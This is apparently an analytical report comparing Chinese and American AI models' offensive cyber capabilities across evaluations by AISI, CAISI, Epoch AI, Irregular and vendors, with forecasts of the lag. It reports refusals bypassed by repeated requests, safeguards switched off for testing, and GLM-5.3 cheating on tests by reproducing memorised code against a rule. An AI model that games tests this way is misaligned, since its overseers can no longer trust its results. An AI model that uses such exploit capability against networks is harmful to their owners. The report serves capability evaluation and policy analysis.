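Several of these people benefit if others believe them. Tang was in effect advertising his company's next model. Amodei wants Washington to keep the best chips from China. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times replied to his September essay with *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests*, in which Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University argued that Amodei was protecting Anthropic from Chinese open-source competitors. But the people who quote a lag of six to nine months want different things. McGuire would halt all exports of AI chips to China, while Sacks, when he was in the White House, pushed to loosen restrictions on Nvidia's sales abroad, according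 to 80,000 Hours. They are unlikely to have settled on nearly the same figure merely because it suited them.

### Good enough for attackers already

Some people think rivals have in effect already caught up because their models can already do what attackers need. A ransomware gang, which locks a victim's files and demands payment, needs to get into one badly maintained network cheaply and without an AI company watching, and it can do that without completing a 32-step test.

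Attackers found AI models useful well before Mythos Preview. Axios noted in its April article that China had used Anthropic's models to automate a spying campaign against 30 organisations, and that criminals had used models to write scripts and automate ransom negotiations. Anthropic could monitor the spies and cut off their access, which they could have avoided by using an open-weight model.

Finding flaws does not require the newest models either. Graham told Axios that Mythos Preview could find tens of thousands of vulnerabilities, but its predecessor, Opus 4.6, had already found about 500 zero-days in open-source software. GLM-5.2, which anyone can download, did about as well as Opus 4.6 on AISI's narrow tasks. Those tasks are short puzzles, and results on them may not predict how well a model searches a large body of real code. If they do even roughly, people outside any vetting scheme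 can now find many serious flaws. Axios reported in June that researchers were already finding many of the same bugs without Mythos.

Axios reported that GLM-5.2 ranked alongside GPT-5.5 on one general leaderboard at about a fifth of the running cost. According to Platformer, Stamos worried that once open-weight models were good enough at finding bugs, ransomware groups could use them for very little money and leave no trace.

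TechRadar's *Chinese cybersecurity company 360 unveils “China's version of Mythos”* reported that in June Zhou Hongyi, the company's founder, presented Tulongfeng, an AI system for finding flaws, and called it the "Chinese Mythos". He also acknowledged a capability gap of 20 to 30% with American models, but in that account he did not explain what the percentage measured. According to Red Hot Cyber's *China responds to the Anthropic Mythos* (2026), he argued that directly copying the American model would not work and that China needed a team of specialised agents instead of a single super-model.

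Zhou is relying on the scaffold, the software that gives a model tools, memory and repeated attempts. For example, suppose a strong model solves a task in 30% of attempts, while a weaker one solves it in 10% and costs a fifth as much. Five attempts with the weaker model then cost the same as one with the stronger, and have a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of at least one success. The weaker model is therefore the better choice if the attempts are independent and the software can tell a success from a failure.

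The argument fails if the weaker model cannot do some necessary step at all, because its chance of success is then zero however often it tries. Failed attempts matter little when an attacker is searching a copy of a program on his own computer for vulnerabilities, but against a live network each one may alert the defenders. So the argument is strongest for vulnerability discovery and weakest for end-to-end attacks on organisations that watch their networks.

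360's evidence is also about discovery, and nearly all of it comes from 360. By April the company claimed to have found close to 1,000 previously unknown vulnerabilities, some of them in Microsoft Office, according to Insurance Journal (2026), which drew on a report by Natto Thoughts, a research group that follows Chinese cybersecurity. In June it claimed 3,432 for Tulongfeng, of which the Chinese government had confirmed 105, or about 3%. The others may be awaiting review, or may be duplicates, trivial faults or mistakes. Experts cited in OODA Loop's *Chinese Cybersecurity Firm's AI Hacking Claims Draw Comparisons to Claude Mythos* cautioned that 360's earlier system seemed to speed up separate stages of research. Human specialists presumably still had to connect those stages, whereas Anthropic said that Mythos Preview had made nearly all its discoveries without human steering.

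Matching Mythos may not matter much to the Chinese state, however. Chinese law requires companies and researchers to report vulnerabilities to the authorities before disclosing them publicly, as it-daily noted, so officials can learn of 360's discoveries before the software's makers have told anyone. Zhou was already arguing in 2018, long before there was an American model to match, that whoever mastered automated vulnerability discovery would have the advantage in both attack and defence.

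The weakness in Zhou's argument is that scaffolds help strong models too. Anthropic has built tools for its Glasswing partners and gives them to trusted security teams on request. A good scaffold might lift a Chinese model to the level Mythos Preview reached in April, but it would not close the gap with a newer American model that has an equally good scaffold.

Whether a model is "good enough" also depends on the victim. AISI concluded that even Mythos Preview had been shown capable of attacking only small, weakly defended networks, and a weaker model is unlikely to do better against a bank or power company with competent security staff. The argument is therefore convincing for ransomware and for spying on careless organisations, but much less so for the sabotage that the Five Eyes warned about.

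### A wider gap that may grow

When Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June, much of the coverage suggested near parity. Tom's Hardware reported that Z.ai's own benchmarks placed the model almost level with Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and 4.8, released in April and May. Axios cited Stanford University's AI Index as suggesting that Chinese models had largely erased the American lead in quality. A month later, AISI's cyber tests indicated a lag of four to seven months, while Z.ai's own scores had implied less than three.

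Zilan Qian, a research scholar at GovAI, which studies AI governance, thinks this happens constantly. In a piece that quotes Amodei's September essay, she answered Americans who argue that the United States cannot slow its AI development because China would overtake it. She writes that evaluations over the past year have consistently put Chinese models behind, yet commentators keep describing China as catching up or about to win. She blames the lingering shock of DeepSeek's success in January 2025 and a habit of mistaking ambitions, often those in government policy documents, for achievements.

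She then asks whether each advantage that people attribute to China could change who leads. On talent, Qian says that of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025, although commentators point to well-known researchers who have gone home. Leading Chinese companies pay roughly an eighth of what their American rivals pay, and a shortage of computing power leaves researchers less room to try out ideas. 80,000 Hours sees the trend differently, noting that more than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degrees in China and that a growing share of them stay there to work. Both can be true, since Qian's figure covers people who had already left China.

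China also generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry accounts for almost two-thirds of its consumption, and Qian argues that power cannot make up for Chinese companies' lack of advanced chips and memory. She says Chinese and American companies pre-train their models on mostly the same data, largely text from the internet, but must make or buy the specialised data used in post-training to teach models particular skills. She cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that post-training used about 5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing power in early 2024 and is projected to use 55% by late 2026. Chinese suppliers of post-training data are at a very early stage compared with American ones. If this is right, progress now depends more on the kind of data that China is weak in.

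Qian writes about the general frontier and asks whether each advantage would let China pull ahead during an American slowdown. She does not estimate when China will have an equivalent of Mythos Preview, and her argument is compatible with one arriving in the spring of 2027. She and Sacks put China behind by roughly the same number of months, but she concludes that it is "nowhere close to catching up" in general capability, while Sacks found the gap alarmingly small. They judge the gap by different standards, and Qian complains in part that nobody she met in Washington could say how large a lead would be enough.

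Analysts of chip controls go further and give reasons why the lag could grow. According to *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, export controls are meant to restrict China's supply of compute while the United States expands its own. The effect should grow if each generation of models needs more chips. Training GPT-4 took about 25,000 chips, and experts cited by CSIS thought a single leading model might need millions by 2030. McGuire made a similar case in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, arguing that Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, cannot catch up with Nvidia.

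McGuire's and Amodei's short forecasts hold only if policy stays much as it is. McGuire expects a Chinese equivalent of Mythos in about seven months because Chinese companies have American chips, American model outputs to train on, and chipmaking machines from the United States, the Netherlands and Japan. Without these inputs, he wrote in April, Chinese models would trail by years, and tighter controls could extend the American lead to 18 months or more. Amodei similarly wrote in his September essay that the measures he proposed, if well executed, would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years".

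The cyber evidence gives a more specific reason to expect a longer wait. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model builds exploits, into a single index and found Mythos Preview around seven months ahead of the trend. If Chinese developers stay four to seven months behind that trend, as AISI measured for GLM-5.2, they will need that time plus the extra seven months, which puts the match between the middle of March and the end of May 2027. That is mostly within Amodei's range but four to seven months after McGuire's date. This estimate leaves out any further delay in the hardest skills. GLM-5.2 was further behind on AISI's multi-step cyber range than on single tasks, and Mythos Preview's biggest advance was in exploits.

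A good objection to the idea of a growing gap is that the lag AISI measured for open-weight models shrank over 2025 and 2026, while American chip controls were in force throughout. Those who expect the gap to widen can answer that distillation hid the controls' effect. 80,000 Hours reports an estimate that compute alone would put China about 13 months behind, roughly twice the gap it measures, and attributes the difference to distillation. This answer would be easier to test if the supply of American model outputs stopped, but that has not happened so far.

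### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement is about which tests count. Zhou counts flaws found, a number that depends on how much software 360 searched and how much it spent. Nobody can convert that count into a lag in months, because no one has given an older American model the same software and budget. Tang's company cited coding and general scores, and McGuire's seven months also describes general ability. Epoch's index gives more weight to exploits, and AISI's ranges test whole attacks. GLM-5.2 looks closest to the frontier on its developer's benchmarks and furthest from it on the ranges. Discovery and cheap exploitation of known flaws are probably the most relevant measures of the threat from criminals to old software. For an attack on a defended power grid, the ranges are more relevant, and Chinese models do worst on them.

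The views also differ on how much Chinese developers depend on the United States. If McGuire is right, the lag depends partly on American policy, and Washington can lengthen it. Beijing denies that premise. After three American security agencies accused Chinese developers in September of maliciously extracting the capabilities of Claude and GPT, China's Commerce Ministry called the claim groundless and said that many AI companies use distillation, according to KPBS. Axios wrote in June that every move to protect the American lead gives rivals another reason to find a way around it. Its example was Sakana AI, a Tokyo company that claims Mythos-level performance for a system that switches between publicly available models. The system still uses American labs' work, so it reduces dependence on any one supplier more than it reduces dependence on the United States.

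Every date in the table is in practice the date on which outsiders notice a match, and a Chinese company or ministry could have a matching model for months before then. Stamos told Axios in June that it was quite possible that the Chinese "have things privately that are really, really good". Four ChinaTalk writers put the chance that Beijing would keep such a model inside laboratories and ministries at between 10% and 45%. Forecasters could also record a match too early. Zhou has already called a system "Chinese Mythos", although he admits that it rests on weaker models, and a forecaster who took the label literally would record a match in June 2026.

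Forecasters also disagree about whether the past lag predicts the next one. Anthropic wrote in June that Mythos Preview continued a long-term trend, which would let rivals catch up after the usual lag. Epoch's index instead shows a jump, and rivals who do not make a similar jump will take longer. American companies may also gain speed by using their own models to build the next ones, which Qian lists among the ways Americans hope to widen the gap. A Chinese model that equalled Mythos Preview at exploit development by early 2027 would be good evidence that the lag had held. If none had appeared by the summer of 2027, forecasts that added a seven-month lag to April would have been wrong, unless such a model existed and nobody outside China had seen it.

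## What independent evaluators have measured

Five organisations that do not sell their own AI models have published cyber tests of recent Chinese models: AISI, CAISI, the Japanese government's AI Safety Institute, the security company Irregular and the research group Epoch AI. Most of their estimates put the best Chinese models four to seven months behind. But the organisations built their tests differently and disagree about how close Z.ai's GLM-5.3, released in August 2026, has come to the restricted American models of April.

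### The scores to match

The AI Security Institute's (AISI) tests of Mythos Preview provide the scores that a rival has to match. AISI's hardest narrow tasks, labelled "expert", require deep knowledge of cybersecurity, and no model could complete one before April 2025. AISI reported that Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts at these tasks, with five attempts per task and up to 50 million tokens per attempt.

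The second score comes from The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step range. AISI counts the attempts that reach the end and averages the number of steps completed per attempt. Mythos Preview finished three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, while Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model at the time, averaged 16. The average is more useful for tracking a rival model that seldom finishes, because its count of finished attempts could stay at zero while it steadily improved. AISI stopped each attempt at 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still making progress at that limit, so an attacker who paid for more tokens would probably get further.

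AISI also has a range called Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on an industrial control system. Mythos Preview failed it in April, but it got stuck in the office part of the network, so the failure is little evidence of its skill with industrial equipment. The newer checkpoint that AISI tested later finished Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts. Anthropic also gave that checkpoint to its partners, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. A rival trying to equal what Glasswing members used therefore has to match the newer checkpoint, which finished The Last Ones twice as often as the first.

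Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish one of AISI's cyber ranges. AISI took this as a sign that the recent gains were not confined to one family of models. This matters for estimating the lag because a skill that two companies reached within a month of each other is less likely to depend on something only Anthropic knows.

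### GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro

AISI published its first comparison of open-weight and closed models in July. It found that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on narrow tasks and the older Opus 4.5 on The Last Ones, a lag of 4 to 7 months. On the narrow tasks, GLM-5.2 also matched GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI released about four months before GLM-5.2, so it matched models from two American companies.

AISI classed only eight of the 70 tasks in that comparison as expert level. It rated 18 as suitable for people with a technical background but little security experience, 25 for apprentices with one to three years in the field, and 19 for practitioners. Each model had five attempts per task, so its expert score depends on 40 attempts at eight problems. The comparison is therefore good evidence about everyday hacking skill but weaker evidence about the expert level, where Mythos Preview stood out. To check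 that the choice of tasks and the token cap had not produced the result, AISI repeated the comparison with its full set of 96 tasks and twenty times as many tokens. Each Chinese model still matched the same American models.

Both Chinese models did worse on The Last Ones. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps and then stalled. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than even Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model that was seven months older and had not been among the best at cyber tasks. DeepSeek's lag on this range was therefore more than seven months, longer than AISI's headline figure. AISI found broadly similar results on its other ranges.

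The gap has probably narrowed since 2025, but two models are a small sample for a trend. The American models that these two matched came out between November and February, before the April jump. As AISI warned, the result therefore can't be used to predict whether open-weight models will reproduce that jump.

The Chinese models were much cheaper to run. At the developers' list prices, a 100-million-token attempt at The Last Ones costs about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. On narrow tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, AISI found that Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task against $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 against $0.28 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, or about 45 times as much. AISI ran the open-weight models on other companies' servers, so real costs may differ. For an attacker who can try again after a failure, DeepSeek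 V4 Pro's low price may make up for some weakness on narrow tasks, but it does not help with the steps on the range that the model never reached.

CAISI tested GLM-5.2 separately and published its findings on 8 July 2026 in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*. It downloaded the weights and ran the model on its own servers. It first reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check its setup.

CAISI relied mainly on two cyber benchmarks. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built the first, ExploitBench, from 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. For each flaw, the model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes the flaw, and must build the most powerful exploit it can. Sixteen markers track its progress, from reaching the faulty code to running any program on the target. The score is the share of all the markers that the model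 reaches, so partial exploits earn credit. CAISI built the second, CTF-Archive, from 285 difficult capture-the-flag challenges, and the score is the share the model solves.

GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench, against 38.1% for Opus 4.8, 40.7% for GPT-5.5 and 57.2% for Mythos Preview. On CTF-Archive it solved 39.3% of the challenges, against 48.4% for Opus 4.8, 70.5% for GPT-5.5 and 65.6% for Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview was far ahead of GPT-5.5 at building exploits but no better on CTF-Archive, so a forecast that a rival will match "the April models" could come true on one benchmark long before the other.

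CAISI combined the scores with those from older benchmarks on its ability scale, where a 400-point increase means ten times the odds of solving a task. If one model has a 50% chance of solving a task, a model 400 points higher has a 91% chance. On this scale, GLM-5.2's cyber ability was similar to that of Opus 4.6. AISI had found the same match using different tasks, which makes it less likely that the lag of about four months is an accident of one test suite.

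GLM-5.2's overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, so its overall lag was about six months. By CAISI's measure, GLM-5.2 was closer to the frontier in cyber skills than in general. The same seems true of DeepSeek V4 Pro, though AISI measured its cyber lag and CAISI measured its overall lag.

To compare the models' capabilities, CAISI ran Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 without the system-level safeguards, such as classifiers, that screen requests from the public. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 plainly malicious requests but none of ten exploit-building tasks that had no openly criminal purpose. An ordinary user may therefore get more help with an exploit from GLM-5.2 than from a stronger American model with its safeguards on. DeepSeek V4 Pro sometimes refused AISI's narrow tasks, but AISI got past the refusals by repeating the requests.

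### Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July. AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment a week later, before the weights were public, and updated it on 12 August. They could run only some of their tests because of the way Moonshot hosted the model.

On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 scored 32.2% and GLM-5.2 scored 24.4%, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. These scores include partial credit, which makes the gap look smaller than it was. Neither Chinese model built an exploit that would let an attacker run any program they chose on the target, while the leading American models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

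The American group's average of 76.2% in July describes the moving frontier. Two weeks earlier, Mythos Preview had scored 57.2% in CAISI's test. The two assessments may have used slightly different set-ups, but GLM-5.2's score rose by only three points between them, so the American group in July probably included models that had already overtaken Mythos Preview. Kimi K3 scored about 25 points below Mythos Preview, the fixed target, and 44 points below the July average.

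UK AISI and CAISI reported that Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps on The Last Ones, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. They did not estimate the lag in months, but AISI's figures from April allow a rough estimate. Kimi K3 scored between Opus 4.6, which averaged 16 steps and came out 161 days earlier, and Mythos Preview, which averaged 22 and came out 100 days earlier. By the usual method, its lag on this range was between 3.3 and 5.3 months, shorter than GLM-5.2's 6.7.

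That estimate treats all steps as equal, but later steps require longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge, as TechInformed pointed out. The five steps between Kimi K3 and Mythos Preview may therefore be worth more than the first five.

Kimi K3 also finished the whole range in one of its ten attempts. Measured by first completion, Moonshot matched Mythos Preview's best-known result in 100 days, but a single success shows little about how often the model would succeed. The 95% confidence interval for the success rate is below 1% to about 45% for Kimi K3's one success in ten, and about 7% to 65% for Mythos Preview's three in ten. The two completion counts are therefore compatible with equal ability. Mythos Preview's higher average, 22 steps to Kimi K3's 17, is better evidence that it was stronger, though AISI measured the two averages months apart.

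The two institutes judged Kimi K3 able to attack small, weakly defended company networks when someone directs it to and gives it a way in. AISI had reached much the same conclusion about Mythos Preview in April. Moonshot has since released Kimi K3's weights, so anyone with enough hardware can now run it. The range had no defenders and contained a route its builders had deliberately put there, so the result does not extend to well-run networks.

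### GLM-5.3

Most of the testing published since the summer has been of GLM-5.3, which Anthropic tested in September. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and campaigns for tighter controls on China, so its test is not independent, but the benchmark it used, ExploitBench, is public and others can run it. GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts (12%) and Mythos Preview in 56 of 410 (14%), according to Kumari's *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (2026). A difference of six attempts could easily be due to chance.

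On this measure, Z.ai matched Mythos Preview's April ability within about five months. GLM-5.2 had produced no complete exploits when AISI and CAISI tested it in July, so the improvement came in a single release. Anthropic saw a smaller improvement on its own private benchmark, where GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4 of 100 tasks, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 did so in none.

Anthropic's rate for Mythos Preview is hard to reconcile with the July finding that leading American models completed exploits for 20 of 41 flaws. Either those models were far better than Mythos Preview, or the two set-ups differed a great deal, and probably both are true. GLM-5.3 therefore may not match the best American models, even though it nearly matched Mythos Preview on ExploitBench.

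Epoch AI reached a less dramatic result on 16 October. Its *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3, the top open-weight model, scored where the closed frontier had stood six to seven months earlier on the Cyber ECI. This version of the Epoch Capabilities Index combines about fifteen benchmarks, mostly of exploit development, and like CAISI's ability scale, it can compare models that took different tests. The same index put Mythos Preview seven months ahead of the trend.

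Counting back the six to seven months from GLM-5.3's release gives January or February 2026, before Anthropic released Mythos Preview. Counting back from the day Epoch published its finding would mix the model's lag with the time Epoch took to test it. That would give March or April and make GLM-5.3 look almost level with Mythos Preview.

According to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses CAISI, placed GLM-5.3 closer to leading American systems, estimating that it trailed them by around four months. It also called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks so far. Four months before August is April, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 came out.

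Epoch places GLM-5.3 near the frontier of January or February, while CAISI places it near that of April. In July, AISI and CAISI had already placed GLM-5.2, a clearly weaker model, at the level of February, so on their scales GLM-5.3 should match a later frontier, as CAISI's estimate implies. Epoch's index must be rating either the Chinese models lower or the American ones higher than AISI and CAISI do. The two estimates for GLM-5.3 differ by two or three months, about as much as the lag changed between 2025 and 2026 on AISI's measure. A lag that one evaluator measured last year therefore cannot safely be compared with one that another measured this autumn.

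Evaluators disagree on whether Chinese models lag further behind in cyber skills than in general. CAISI measured a shorter lag for GLM-5.2 in cyber skills than overall. Epoch AI found a longer lag in cyber, at six to seven months for GLM-5.3, compared with four months for open-weight models in general between January and May.

On 29 October Epoch published a test that did not estimate how far developers outside the United States lag. Open-source developers often publish a security fix in their code some time before users receive it in an update. Epoch gave GLM-5.3 fixes of this kind for the Firefox browser, and the model turned them into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The exploits need only one click from the victim. The result bears directly on the danger to organisations that install updates slowly, because the model attacked real software and had to finish the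 exploit. Epoch's summary does not include a comparison with American models, but attackers could use these exploits even if GLM-5.3 is less capable than Mythos Preview.

Japan's AI Safety Institute, part of a government information technology agency, published its own evaluation the next day. It found GLM-5.3 more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to the 日本時事新聞 report *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026). This supports Anthropic's finding of a large improvement, and the institute has no model to sell. However, the evaluation compares two Chinese models with each other, so it doesn't show how far either is from American models.

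Irregular tested whether GLM-5.3 can carry out whole attacks. Its benchmark, CyScenarioBench, draws on real incidents and requires the model to choose a path through a simulated network, complete interdependent stages and recover when an approach fails. GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 scenarios at least once, according to Pogorelec's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model, and GLM-5.3 refused none of the tasks. The cheating in the title occurred in separate tests, where the model repeatedly reproduced code from memory despite a rule against it.

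"At least once" is a generous standard, because one success in many attempts counts the same as succeeding every time. Even so, GLM-5.3 was well behind. Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests* reports that leading closed models completed nine of ten and twelve of twelve scenarios in separate evaluations. The Straits Times identified the first of these models as GPT-6 Astra. The sets of scenarios were not identical, so the percentages cannot be compared exactly, but that difference is unlikely to explain a gap between 23% and 90% or more.

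Irregular did not give a lag in months, but it noted that GLM-5.3's results followed a progression it had seen in closed models, starting with GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and continuing through 2026. If GLM-5.3 is now where GPT-5.2 was, it trails by about eight months on whole attacks, or by less if it matches a later model in that series.

### Zero Energy, a harder range

By July the leading American models were completing almost nine-tenths of the steps on The Last Ones, and four publicly released closed models had finished it, so the range could no longer separate the best models well. AISI had been building harder ranges, and on 1 December it published the first results for one of them in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026).

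Zero Energy imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. It has separate systems for office work, management and research, and its protections include software that monitors individual machines for intruders. AISI did not deliberately build in a route for attackers. The models began with a network connection but no account, and had to gain administrative control of the research systems. AISI spent five months on Zero Energy and expected no model released in 2026 to solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

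OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved AISI's hardened cyber range in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, solved it in every run it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The typical GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The improvement from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra was as abrupt as any in AISI's earlier tests.

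AISI listed many limitations of its test. It had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, nobody was monitoring the network or responding to alarms, and one of Windows' main defences was disabled because it did not work well in the simulation. The network was small and had no cloud services, unlike most companies' networks. A configuration mistake also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which helped review the design, cautioned that the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team. However, AISI thought the models could probably do more than it had observed, and it did not try to measure how much they would help a human attacker.

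AISI tested only OpenAI's models on Zero Energy, though it expects to test other developers' models. GPT-5.6 Sol, which came out after Mythos Preview, could not solve the range at all, so a rival that only matched the April models would probably fail too. GLM-5.3 completed only three of Irregular's 13 scenarios, which gives no reason to expect it to do better. A Chinese company could therefore match Mythos Preview in early 2027 and still have no model able to break into a network that an American model had been solving since the autumn.

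The table lists the independent results and leaves out Anthropic's. Where an evaluator gave no lag, the table shows the comparison closest to a lag estimate. GLM-5.3 appears to be the newest Chinese model with published results from independent evaluators.

| Evaluator | Date | Model | Skill tested | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Overall ability | About 8 months |
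| AISI | July 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Narrow cyber tasks | 5.0 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | The Last Ones | More than 7 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Narrow cyber tasks | 4.3 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | 6.7 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber ability | About 4 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Overall ability | About 6 months |
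| UK AISI and CAISI | July 2026 | Kimi K3 | ExploitBench | None given; 32%, against 76% for leading American models |
| UK AISI and CAISI | July 2026 | Kimi K3 | The Last Ones | None given; 3.3 to 5.3 months by average steps |
| US National Institute of Standards and Technology, in The Straits Times | Autumn 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber ability | About 4 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber ECI | 6 to 7 months |
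| Irregular, in Pogorelec | October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Multi-stage attack scenarios | None given; 3 of 13, against 9 of 10 and 12 of 12 in separate tests |
| Japan's AI Safety Institute, in 日本時事新聞 | October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Exploit development | None given; more than twice its predecessor's ability |

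## Why some tests show parity and others a wide gap

GLM-5.3 completed three of Irregular's 13 attack scenarios, while leading American models completed nearly all of theirs. In the same autumn, two companies published tests in which Chinese models beat American ones or came within a few points of them. These results are mostly compatible because the tests set different tasks and gave the models different amounts of help, and some American models refused to attempt the work. Few of the tests that suggest parity included a restricted American model.

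### The results that suggest parity

Semgrep, a company that sells software for finding flaws in code, published an early result of this kind in June. *We have Mythos at Home* (2026) reports a test in which models searched real open-source web applications for one common flaw, where the application hands over a record without checking that the user may see it. Semgrep ranked the models by F1, a score that combines precision (the share of reported flaws that are real) with recall (the share of real flaws that the model reports). GLM-5.2 scored 39% with little more than a prompt. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, scored 32%, which seems to be an average of 37% with Opus 4.6 and 28% with later Opus models. GLM-5.2 therefore led the best Claude result by two points, in a single run. Semgrep's own product scored 53% with Opus 4.8 and 61% with GPT-5.5, so the company had a commercial interest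 in showing that the software around a model matters more than the model.

Semgrep repeated the test in August, on the day Z.ai released GLM-5.3, and reported the results in *GLM-5.3 delivers Opus 4.8-level cybersecurity results* (2026). GLM-5.2 scored 27%, 12 points less than in June, so its earlier two-point lead over Claude meant little. GLM-5.3 and Opus 4.8 both scored 24%, but Anthropic had already released Claude Opus 5, which scored 66%. Opus 5 found 59% of the real flaws, and GLM-5.3 found 14%.

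Z.ai's page *GLM-5.3*, published with the model, ranks it first on CyberGym, a benchmark of known software flaws, with 84.5% against 83.8% for Fable 5 and 83.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. TrendAI, a security company, lists what seems to be the same 83.8% as the score of Mythos 5, but Z.ai's table labels it "Fable 5 (w/ fallback)", the public version with its safeguards on. Z.ai therefore did not compare GLM-5.3 with a restricted model.

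In November the evaluation company Vals AI included a restricted US model in a test that counted how many objectives each model reached in two simulated company networks. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* reported the results from an article in WIRED. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol Daybreak, the restricted model, reached about 81% of the objectives, and an open-weight DeepSeek model reached 73%. In the harder network, where a model had to break into one company to reach another, OpenAI's model met 27 of 31 objectives and DeepSeek's met 21.

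According to The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей*, the two percentages are averages over the two networks. If each network counts equally, OpenAI's model reached about 75% in the easier one and DeepSeek's about 78%, so the entire American lead comes from the harder network, where OpenAI's model scored 19 points higher. This fits AISI's finding that Chinese models keep up on short tasks but fall behind on long ones.

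A Security, an Israeli company, reported the most favourable result for Chinese models on 23 November. It used each model to run the company's system of four exploitation agents, which attacked web applications containing 14 planted flaws each. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws in every run and GLM-5.3 found 86% per run, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash also found 86%, and the other models, from Google, xAI and OpenAI, did worse. These percentages correspond to 13 and 12 flaws, so the leaders differed by about one flaw per application. A Security did not test any Anthropic models or any restricted models.

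Z.ai claims that its models have found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. Like 360's count for Tulongfeng, the figure cannot be compared with any American model's results.

| Test | Tester's interest | Restricted American model included | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semgrep, June | Sells a competing product | No | GLM-5.2 39%, Claude Code 32% |
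| Semgrep, August | Sells a competing product | No | GLM-5.3 24%, Opus 4.8 24%, Opus 5 66% |
| Z.ai, CyberGym, August | Makes GLM-5.3 | No | GLM-5.3 84.5%, Fable 5 83.8%, GPT-5.6 Sol 83.6% |
| Vals AI, two networks, November | Evaluates models commercially | Yes, GPT-6 Sol Daybreak | DeepSeek 73%, GPT-6 Sol Daybreak 81% |
| A Security, November | Built the system that ran the models | No | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 93%, GLM-5.3 86%, best American model 86% |

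### Triggering a flaw and exploiting it

Z.ai's table contains the clearest example of two tests showing different gaps between the same models. On CyberGym, the models are almost level: GLM-5.3 scored 84.5%, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 84.5% on TrendAI's scoreboard and 83.6% according to Z.ai. On ExploitGym, Z.ai reports that GLM-5.3 solved 130 of 869 tasks (15.0%) in six hours and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 293 (33.7%). With a two-hour limit, they solved 105 and 216.

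CyberGym has 1,507 tasks built from flaws that Google's automated testing service had found in open-source software. In the standard version, described in Tencent (2026), the model receives the vulnerable source code and a general description of the flaw, and must produce an input that triggers it. ExploitGym gives the model an input that already triggers a flaw in an ordinary program, Chrome's V8 engine or the Linux kernel, and the model must develop that input into a working exploit.

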